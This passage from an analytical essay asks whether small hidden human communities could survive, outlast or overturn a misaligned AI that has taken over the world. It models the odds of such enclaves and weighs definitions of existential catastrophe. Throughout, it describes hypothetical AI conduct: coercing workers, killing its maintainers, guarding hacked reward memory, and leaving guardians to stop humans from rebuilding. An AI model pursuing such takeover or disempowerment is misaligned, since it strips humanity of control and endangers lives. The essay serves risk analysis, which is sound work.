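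Buterin names three conditions for his defences to work: local authorities that the hostile AI doesn't control run physical security, the AI can't hack everyone's defences at once, and it doesn't control public information so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves. Under an AI ruler, the first condition has already failed, and the others probably have too. People in an enclave can no longer improve defences worldwide, and they have only the equipment they brought with them, which wears out.

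Deterrence is also much harder for a group that begins after the takeover. The villagers in the valley can inflict almost no loss, so *L* is close to zero. Even if they built a serious weapon, it could deter the ruler only if the ruler knew about it, and revealing it would end their secrecy. A ruler that found out early would have a strong reason to strike before the weapon was ready. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite opposition from a much richer enemy, but it already had artillery within range of Seoul and a powerful neighbour in China. Even a working deterrent would protect the villagers without giving them control of anything outside the valley.

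A commenter on Kokotajlo's post considers people hiding in a bunker for decades, perhaps with a small loyal AI and machines that recycle their food, water and air. He thinks the ruler could ignore them, because they would need a stronger economy than the ruler's to win and couldn't build one without being noticed. Castro defeated Batista without a stronger economy, so this may overstate what victory takes. But Castro could win over the people Batista depended on, and the AI ruler doesn't depend on anyone.

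People would have the most leverage before the ruler had automated its mines, power stations and weapons. Strikes would still hurt it then, soldiers could still change sides, and its economy would not yet have grown out of reach. Billions of people could use that leverage, mostly in cities and factories rather than in remote valleys. If they succeeded, they would stop the takeover before it was complete. By the time an enclave had lived quietly for ten years, that opportunity would almost certainly have passed.

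## Whether survivors could outlast the AI ruler

Under premise (5*), the villagers only have to be alive when the ruler fails, not defeat it. The ruler could break down because it killed the people who maintained it. It could also stop on its own, split into warring parts, leave the planet, or lose its machines to a natural disaster. Several of these events would be more dangerous to three hundred farmers than to the ruler.

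### Killing people too soon

An AI could take over before it was able to keep its own machines running. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that if the AI then killed everyone, it would also destroy itself. Power stations need people to run them and replace broken parts. The processors that run AI last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires a very complicated supply chain and a lot of tacit knowledge.

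This is more a reason for an AI to wait than a prediction that it would fail. An AI with long-term goals wouldn't want to stake its future on untested skills. It could practise first, although people might notice it learning to make chips. Or it could persuade or force the workers to carry on until it had learned their jobs. One reader complained that the post overstates the AI's difficulties without trying to solve them as the AI would. For example, the AI could run fewer copies of itself. If a sixth of its processors failed each year, about 3% would still work after 20 years. An AI that started with ten million would have roughly 260,000 left, and would have had two decades to learn chipmaking, provided it could keep the electricity on.

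Nobody knows how soon AI could do without people. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, calls this milestone a self-sufficient AI population: AI systems, with their factories, mines and robots, that could go on making more copies of themselves if every human dropped dead. Writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence at the start of 2026, she thought it more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, according to the debate between Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*

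Lee thinks that robots break down too often and that their hands are too clumsy. He also suggests that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on those workers' skills, because it is profitable, and that a capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Cotra suggests that a highly automated AI economy might still need thousands of people, while Lee thinks it would need tens of millions, since a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone there.

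The villagers' ruler has run the world's mines and power stations for ten years, longer than its first processors would normally last, so it can probably make new ones. A ruler that couldn't might be gone within a decade or two. That is the best case for a hidden group, which would only have to outlast the ruler's spare parts. The survivors would also find cities full of tools that humans had designed and could understand.

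### Stopping, fighting and leaving

An AI ruler could also stop operating while its factories still worked. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) includes this among five ways in which an AI takeover could go wrong. The AI might modify itself to receive unlimited reward without pursuing its goal. Or it might switch itself off because it expected the future to have negative value by its own measure.

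Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sort AI disasters by the stage of development at which they occur. They write that at the latest stage, an AI might finish its task, fall into an endless loop, lose control of its surroundings while restarting, or conclude that its goals were arbitrary.

Turchin and Denkenberger consider it improbable that an AI ruler would halt long after taking power, and they seem to be right. If the ruler consists of many copies, the working ones could restart any that stopped, unless they all had the same fault. An AI prone to rewarding itself for nothing would also probably have done so before it conquered the world. An AI that had corrupted its own goal would not necessarily become inactive, either. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that it might build ever larger blocks of memory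 to hold a higher score. It would then have a reason to guard that memory, and might go on treating people as a threat.

Some of the ruler's machines might keep running even if the ruler stopped. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that robots could keep working without central supervision, and that military drones could start wars. A patrol with standing orders to destroy unknown settlements could keep attacking them without further instructions.

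An AI ruler could spread control among many systems to make a single fatal fault less likely. Turchin and Denkenberger think such a design would resist bugs better but would be more prone to war between its parts. War would help the survivors only if the factions ruined one another, because a clear winner would be a new ruler. War could also kill the survivors, since open war between AIs could affect the whole surface of the Earth, much as a nuclear war would harm countries that had no part in it.

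An AI ruler might leave Earth, since most of what it could use lies in space, but Turchin and Denkenberger expect it to leave a guardian behind to stop humans from building another AI or space weapons. People might live much as they do now, but they would still be disempowered, in Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, and unable to build a good defence against asteroids. The AI might even leave them in the dark if it surrounded the sun with solar collectors. Humans would regain control only if the ruler left nothing behind to enforce its wishes, and a ruler that feared rivals would have strong reason to leave a guardian.

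### How long a ruler could last

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution could last millions of years, partly because computers can preserve information almost perfectly. The simplest method is to keep several copies and go with the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of an error at a given point, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 times, and with five, about once in 100,000. A village that passes its crafts from master to apprentice can't correct errors this way.

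Natural disasters seem unlikely to end such a ruler. Local ones wouldn't matter if it kept everything it needed in many places. For global ones, Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of causing human extinction or a collapse without recovery, or roughly one in a million per year. A ruler made of machines should be safer than humanity, partly because machines don't catch diseases. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions do most of their worldwide damage by filling the air with dust that blocks the sun for years. A ruler could get through those years on nuclear power or stored energy, while the villagers would starve after a failed harvest or two.

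Geomagnetic storms, caused by outbursts on the sun, are an exception because they can damage power grids but don't harm crops. Planned Obsolescence names them as a threat that a self-sufficient AI might have to prepare for. A ruler that kept spare equipment disconnected and in storage could probably recover. The ruler might also run out of a material that machines need and farmers don't, such as helium. But an economy large enough to exhaust Earth's helium might well make the planet unlivable first.

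Hanson, who proposed the refuge in a mine, doubts that AI systems would keep the same goals forever just because they don't have to die. In his Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that firms, cities and nations can also last indefinitely, yet their values often change, and that software "consistently rots". Finnveden and colleagues partly agree, since error correction keeps stored data intact but can't stop an AI's goals from shifting as it learns about the world. They suggest that a very cautious institution could avoid the problem by giving up new ideas and technology altogether.

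Hanson's objection gives less reason for hope about the villagers' chances than it seems to. A ruler whose goals had changed would still own every factory, so the villagers would gain only if the change made it kind, careless or divided.

A more important limit on the claim about millions of years is that it concerns what a well-designed institution could achieve. Finnveden and colleagues leave aside whether a stable institution would be possible after a misaligned AI had taken over. They also allow that an institution's own values might lead it to stop. Still, a flawed ruler wouldn't need to be perfectly stable from the start. It could make itself safe for a few decades and use that time to make itself safe for a few centuries.

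### A model of waiting

A simple model shows what the villagers' chances depend on. Its inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured either of them. Let *h* be the chance each year that an enclave is lost and *f* the chance each year that the ruler fails, and suppose that both stay constant. The enclave outlasts the ruler if the ruler's failure comes first, which has a probability of about

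*f* / (*f* + *h*).

As Growiec and Prettner note, something with a constant yearly risk *m* of ending lasts 1/*m* years on average. If the yearly risk is 1% for an enclave (*h*) and 0.1% for the ruler (*f*), the enclave lasts 100 years on average and the ruler 1,000. The enclave then has about a 9% chance of outlasting the ruler.

Ten enclaves might seem to give ten separate 9% chances, which would make the chance of at least one success 61%. That is too high even if the enclaves are lost independently, because they are all waiting for the same ruler. If it lasts 5,000 years, all ten will almost certainly have gone. To get the right figure, we can follow the losses one at a time. While *k* enclaves remain, the chance that another enclave is lost before the ruler fails is *kh* / (*kh* + *f*). The chance that all ten go first is therefore

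(10/10.1) × (9/9.1) × … × (1/1.1) ≈ 0.75,

which leaves a 25% chance that at least one outlasts the ruler. A hundred enclaves would raise it only to about 40%. The ruler's lifespan matters far more than the number of enclaves, as the table shows for *h* = 1%.

| Ruler's average lifespan | Yearly chance of failure | One enclave outlasts it | At least one of ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1% | 50% | 91% |
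| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 9% | 25% |
| 10,000 years | 0.01% | 1% | 3% |
| 1 million years | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

The bottom row uses the one-in-a-million figure for natural disasters. If only natural disasters could end the ruler, survivors would have almost no hope of outlasting it.

The result is also sensitive to *h*. If an undisturbed village had a 90% chance of lasting 400 years, roughly in line with White's simulations of groups of more than 150 people, *h* would be only about 0.026%. The village would then have a 79% chance of outlasting a ruler that lasts 1,000 years on average. The villagers' prospects therefore depend more on whether the ruler and its factories leave them alone than on their genes.

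The enclaves' losses would probably not be independent. One search could find several of them, and factories spreading over the last wild land would reach them all. If half of the 1% yearly risk came from events that would destroy every enclave at once, the chance that at least one of the ten outlasts the ruler would fall from 25% to about 16%. Adding more enclaves could not raise it above 17%.

The rates would not be constant either. A new ruler has untested industry and perhaps some surviving rivals, so it is most likely to fail early, and it can fix its weaknesses if it survives. We also don't know how durable the ruler would be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it is fragile, with *f* at 1%, and an 80% chance that it is durable, with *f* at one in a million. A single enclave then has about a 10% chance of outlasting it, nearly all of which comes from the fragile case. If the ruler lasts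 300 years, the chance that it is fragile falls to about 1%. The villagers are therefore most likely to outlast the ruler in the first century or two, and later generations would have less reason to expect it to fail.

The model also treats the two risks as independent. A ruler that was slowly failing might stop searching, which would lower *h* as *f* rose. But a war or an asteroid large enough to destroy the ruler could also kill the villagers in the same year, and this would still count as a success in the formula if the ruler was destroyed first.

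### The Earth afterwards

The villagers can outlast the ruler only if it leaves their valley fit to live in, so if they succeed, people will be able to farm in at least one place on Earth. The rest of the planet could be in much worse condition. A ruler that had no use for crops might have dug up or paved over most of the good land, and its industry might have changed the climate or poisoned the rivers. Once it stopped running, no one would maintain the things it had looked after, including dams and stores of dangerous chemicals.

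The machines an AI ruler left behind might be of little use to survivors. Growiec and Prettner expect such a ruler to replace human-made machines with new kinds that nobody could operate or maintain without it. In that case, survivors would have plenty of metal but no working industry, and would still have to rebuild from a small base.

Survivors would also have trouble telling whether the ruler had permanently shut down. From hiding, a dead ruler would look much like one that was restarting, or one that had never been interested in them. If they lit furnaces during a pause, they could reveal themselves to a ruler about to recover. Waiting another twenty years would be safer, though a stored copy could restart much later. A different AI could also take over, since the old ruler would no longer be guarding against rivals.

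### Who would rebuild

Many more people might live under the ruler than in hiding. Greenblatt thought it more likely than not that humanity would survive a takeover. A ruler might also keep people alive because it benefited from their work. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that a misaligned AI wouldn't necessarily be catastrophic for humanity, even if it were vastly stronger. The paper's bleakest case is an AI with no long-term stake in humanity's future. If Lee is right about the mines, a ruler might need tens of millions of workers for decades.

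People who had depended on the ruler would be in serious trouble when it stopped, and a city whose food, water and power all came from machines could run short within days. Growiec and Prettner think humanity might fall back to a primitive level of technology amid widespread violence, which might or might not threaten human survival. The ruler's workers might know less than their experience suggests. Lee imagines people wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them exactly what to do. Many of these workers would remember the movements without ever having learned the reasons for them.

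Even so, people outside the valley would far outnumber those in it. If eight billion people were alive when the ruler stopped and 99% of them died in the famine and fighting that followed, 80 million would remain, not far below the 100 million that Stross guessed a modern economy needs. There would be about 270,000 of them for each person in the valley. They would live among the scrap, the roads and whatever machines still worked. They would probably include some farmers and mechanics, and they could trade and copy one another's successes.

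The three hundred villagers could still help. Their seed, breeding animals and generations of practice at living without machines might save many lives in the nearest towns. They might also remember how people governed themselves before the takeover. But they couldn't feed a city, and hungry strangers might eat the seed before anyone planted it, so the villagers would have some reason to keep hiding from other people. Remote communities that the ruler had tolerated would have much the same skills. By Beckstead's test, a farming village would rarely determine whether humanity recovered while tens of millions of other people were alive.

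Hidden groups would decide the outcome mainly if everyone else had died. But most of the extinction risk Greenblatt describes comes from industrial expansion, which would kill people in hidden valleys too. That leaves the case where an AI ruler killed everyone it could find, left the land habitable, and then failed before it found the rest. The most likely example is probably the one AI Impacts warns about, an AI that killed its maintenance workers before it could replace them.

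## What hidden survivors are worth if they cannot regain power

Suppose the ruler never fails and nobody defeats it. The valley's people farm and raise children for as long as their luck lasts, but nothing they do affects the world outside. They have prevented human extinction, but it is less clear that they have prevented an *existential catastrophe*, the wider kind of disaster that many writers on AI risk most want to avoid.

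### What Bostrom and Ord count as a catastrophe

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) defines an existential risk as one that could prematurely end intelligent life that originated on Earth, or permanently and drastically destroy its "potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

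Extinction meets both definitions, but neither requires it. In what Bostrom calls *permanent stagnation*, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning close to the highest possible productivity and control over nature. In a *flawed realization*, humanity reaches technological maturity but achieves only a small part of what it could have achieved, and nobody can fix this. Ord similarly includes a world whose civilization never recovers and a world stuck in a dystopia. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, which introduced the term, already had a category called "crunches", in which human life continues but can never develop much further.

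In one of Bostrom's examples, which resembles the valley, a few people live miserably in "a wrecked ecosystem" while great technological powers go unused. He expects general agreement that this would be an existential catastrophe "if not reversed". The villagers may be happier and their valley greener, but they are no closer to a larger future.

Both definitions use "humanity" broadly enough that it could include an AI ruler. Bostrom means all intelligent life that began on Earth, and *Are existential risks just about humanity?* points out that Ord includes any new kinds of moral agents that people create. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that a takeover by an AI without feelings, followed by human extinction, need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI created huge numbers of other beings with very good lives. Whether a takeover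 counts as an existential catastrophe could therefore depend on what the ruler creates and whether any beings benefit from it, which the villagers have no way of knowing. People who fear a takeover usually assume that the ruler's world would contain little of value.

### Whether one free village keeps the future open

Someone could reply that humanity's potential is safe as long as free people exist, because their descendants might still cure every disease and settle other planets. On this view, the takeover has only delayed the good future.

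This treats potential as the value of the best future that remains possible. Greaves rejects that reading because it makes potential almost indestructible. Even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity, so strictly speaking the best possible future never changes. She also describes a world dictatorship that will very likely last until humans die out, though rebels have about a 1% chance of overthrowing it. She still counts the dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, even though the best possible future is as good as it was before. The valley offers a similar chance of recovery, probably a smaller one.

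In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that a regime with a slight chance of escape causes trouble for Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, which requires a permanent loss. It seems wrong to say that such a regime isn't a catastrophe, since we have the same reasons to avoid it as an inescapable one. But if we call it a catastrophe and humanity later escapes, the loss wasn't permanent. They propose to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value", where expected value is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability.

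### One in ten and one in a million

Suppose that humanity had a probability *p* of a good long future just before the takeover, and that afterwards its only hope is a reversal with probability *r*. If every other future is worth almost nothing by comparison, the takeover destroys this share of the expected value:

1 − *r*/*p*

| Chance of reversal | Share lost if a good future had been certain | Share lost if it had been a coin toss |
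|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | None |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 80% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 98% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9999% | 99.9998% |

Greaves suggests that a "large fraction" might mean 90%, though she thinks 50% would also be reasonable. If hidden survivors have a one-in-a-million chance of regaining power, the AI takeover is a catastrophe by either standard. If they have a one-in-ten chance, it is a catastrophe by the 50% standard and at most a borderline case by the 90% standard.

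Calling disempowerment "permanent" seems to require a stricter standard. A patient with a one in ten chance of recovery is gravely ill, but few doctors would call the illness incurable. In a passage quoted by Convergence Analysis, Ord allows for "some remote chance of recovery" in an existential catastrophe and deliberately leaves the threshold vague. One in ten is too high to count as remote, though one in a million surely does. So if the valley had a one in ten chance of reversal, the takeover could be an existential catastrophe in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's sense without the disempowerment being permanent. I would start to call it permanent somewhere around one in a hundred, but these definitions don't set a number.

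Sienicki and Sienicki add that a low estimated chance of recovery is not the same as irreversibility. If a one-in-a-million escape happened, Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call it an *existential eucatastrophe*, a sudden and very large gain in expected value. They would also count the end of the last hope as a second existential catastrophe, so the ruler would cause one by destroying the last enclave on Earth, even if that enclave had only ever had a one-in-a-million chance of escape.

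Even a one-in-a-million chance of regaining power could be worth a great deal. Bostrom's most cautious estimate is that Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, which amounts to at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. One millionth of that is ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. But this assumes that humanity would be safe for all that time once it had regained power. If it instead faced a 1% risk of extinction every century, it would last about 10,000 years on average, and the chance would be worth about 100,000 lives. That is still far more than the three hundred in the valley, so a chance of recovery can be worth protecting even when the loss of power is permanent for practical purposes.

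These figures also depend on whose probabilities we use. Greaves imagines an AI-backed dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow, though only its inner circle knows this. A resistance movement keeps hoping, which is rational given what its members know. She would say the catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took over, and that finding out the truth would only be evidence of it. The villagers might likewise have good reason to believe they have a one in ten chance of regaining power when they actually have none.

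### Who could change things, and how

Ord describes lock-in as a state in which important features of a civilization's future "are almost impossible to change". *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden et al.) objects that whether change is almost impossible depends on whose abilities we consider and what options we think they have.

The AI ruler could hand power back to humans at any time but doesn't want to. If we count the ruler among those who could change things, human disempowerment is easy to reverse and nothing is locked in, which can't be right.

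Counting only humans doesn't solve the problem, because we still have to decide what the villagers are able to do. Some sequence of keystrokes might shut the ruler down, and any villager could physically type it. In that weak sense they are able to win, but they can't do it on purpose because they don't know the sequence.

Finnveden and his co-authors define lock-in by probability. A feature of the future that was genuinely uncertain becomes locked in when far fewer outcomes still have a serious chance. The probabilities are roughly those an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilizations. Suppose this observer had seen a million worlds with an AI ruler and people hidden in a valley. Human disempowerment would be locked in if humans regained power in only one of those worlds, but not if they did so in 100,000.

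This seems a better test for the valley because it doesn't require anyone to list the villagers' options. An acknowledged weakness is that it treats a rash, irreversible decision like the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to changing its mind. Similarly, it can't distinguish villagers who could retake the world but prefer to keep herding goats from villagers who are powerless to retake it, because the probability of reversal might be close to zero in both cases.

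### What a few thousand powerless lives are worth

If the valley, or several valleys together, held a steady 3,000 people who lived to 60 on average, about 50 children would be born each year. That would add up to 500,000 lives over 10,000 years and 50 million over a million years.

Bostrom starts from the view that lives usually have positive value, that their values add up, and that it doesn't matter when a life takes place. On this view, each of those 50 million people counts in full, but together they are only one 200-millionth of the 10<sup>16</sup> lives in his cautious estimate, so almost all the potential value is still lost. Ord's ambitions are larger, and *The Precipice* opens with the thought that humanity might have trillions of years to explore billions of worlds.

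The best-known argument for this view is a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believes most people see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thinks the difference between the two wars is far greater, because the surviving 1% could have nearly all of human history ahead of them.

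Parfit's argument values the 1% who survive his hypothetical war mainly for the civilization their descendants could build. If the ruler never lets the villagers' descendants build one, the valley's world is closer to the war that kills everyone than to the war that leaves survivors. The usual case for refuges also depends on survivors rebuilding. Matheny, in a passage quoted by Beckstead, wrote that the thousands of years a hundred survivors would need to repopulate the Earth "would be a small setback compared to extinction". Beckstead notes that refuges look like poor value per life saved and only become attractive once future generations count. Jebari's shelter would cost $2 billion for 150 people, or about $13 million each, which is hard to defend if they can never rebuild.

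Other philosophers doubt that people who are never born lose anything. Jan Narveson's slogan from the 1970s was that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On this view, the worst thing about a takeover is what it does to the people alive at the time. The three hundred villagers matter exactly as much as any other three hundred people, however few humans are left. Greaves says the implications of such views for extinction are less clear. A refuge's value would at least depend, like that of any other rescue, on how many people it saved and how well they lived.

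Robert Adams, whom Bostrom also quotes, values continuity. He describes the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which we owe "some loyalty". It includes the search for knowledge, the arts, the hope of a fairer society and people's hopes for their grandchildren. The villagers continue this project by telling old stories, arguing about what is fair and teaching their children to read. For someone who thinks as Adams does, the difference between three hundred people and none is enormous, whatever happens in the rest of the universe.

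But they can carry on only a little of it. People speak about 7,000 languages today, and the valley might keep one or two. Its library might hold the plays of Shakespeare and nothing in Yoruba. Bostrom thinks an existential catastrophe would either end Adams's project or drastically curtail it, and in the valley it would clearly be curtailed.

Bostrom also argues that we may not yet know what is most worth having, so we should preserve our ability to recognise it and to steer towards it. The villagers could still recognise it, and over the centuries they might work out what a good future would have been, but they could not bring any of it about.

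### The risk that the lives are bad

All this assumes that life in the valley is worth living. Bostrom conceded in a 2002 paper that extinction would be no disaster if it were better not to exist. David Benatar defends a view of this kind. He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. On his view, a child who is never born avoids all pain and is deprived of nothing, so being born is always a harm. If Benatar is right, it would be better if the villagers had no more children, however happy those children would be.

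Few people accept Benatar's conclusion, but someone who gives much more weight to suffering than to happiness could still reasonably doubt that a thousand years of village life is a good thing. Before modern medicine, close to half of all children died before they grew up. The villagers should do much better than that because they know about germs and clean water, but they would still face food shortages in spring, and difficult births and infected teeth without a hospital.

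The Lykovs give a little evidence on the other side. After the geologists found the family, the youngest daughter, Agafia, could have moved to a village, but she stayed in the forest and was still living there decades later. One woman's choice doesn't prove much. She had grown up knowing nothing else, but so would anyone born in the valley.

Greaves mentions the harm humans do to other animals as another reason for welcoming extinction. This applies much less to the valley than to today's world, because a few thousand herders keep some goats, while eight billion people keep and kill tens of billions of animals a year.

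### How hope could make things worse

A group that prepares to regain power can lose the ruler's toleration, and it may also endanger people who had no part in the plan. A ruler that found weapons in one valley would have a reason to search the others. It might also reconsider whether to keep alive any people in its cities, although it would have no need to kill them if it could guard them as easily as Christiano expects.

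Bostrom's 2002 paper discusses *crisis instability*, a situation in which each side has a strong incentive to strike first. He had evenly matched rivals in mind. The valley is far weaker than the ruler, but the incentives are similar. Villagers who had built a serious weapon would want to use it before the ruler found it, and a ruler that had found it would have nothing to gain by waiting.

Preparing to fight could even lower the chance of reversal, because the villagers might also regain their freedom by outlasting the ruler. Take the earlier case in which the ruler has a 20% chance of being fragile and a quiet enclave faces a 1% risk of loss each year. That enclave has about a 10% chance of outlasting the ruler. If preparing for war raised the yearly risk to 5%, the chance would fall to

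0.20 × 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) ≈ 3%.

The fighters would then need about a 7% chance of outright victory to make up the difference. Nothing in the record of insurgencies or the arguments about entrenched AI suggests that a village could have odds that good. So with these numbers, even someone who cared only about reversal should prefer the quiet enclave.

The conflict is sharper if the ruler is almost certain to last, because waiting then achieves very little. Even then, I don't think a one in 200 million chance of victory should persuade anyone to risk all 50 million lives that the valleys might otherwise hold. If victory would allow 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, that chance does equal 50 million expected lives, but nobody can tell a chance that small from zero. An attack might also do more harm than good, for instance by provoking a ruler that would otherwise have handed back power one day.

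### Built to last or built to fight

A refuge built to last quietly would have fields, seed, livestock, simple tools and enough people to marry outside their own families. It would do without heavy industry, weapons and powerful computers. If the ruler already knew about the refuge, its founders might even want the ruler to be able to check that it had none of these. A refuge built to fight would need most of what the quiet one left out, along with fuel, specialists and someone with the authority to keep everyone working towards a war that might be centuries away. Its people could end up much less free than those in the quiet refuge, which would be a serious loss if freedom is the main advantage an enclave has over the ruler's cities.

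The quiet refuge gives up the ability to seize an opportunity. If the ruler's factions went to war and its machines stopped for a year, a village of farmers could do little to take advantage. The village would also lose technical skills that nobody used, and it could hardly keep plans for overthrowing the ruler without risking the ruler's tolerance.

The founders would also have to decide what to tell the children. If the children learned that humans once ran the world and might do so again, one of their descendants might light a furnace and reveal the village. Keeping this history from them would probably be safer, but then if the machines ever stopped, nobody in the village would understand what had happened.
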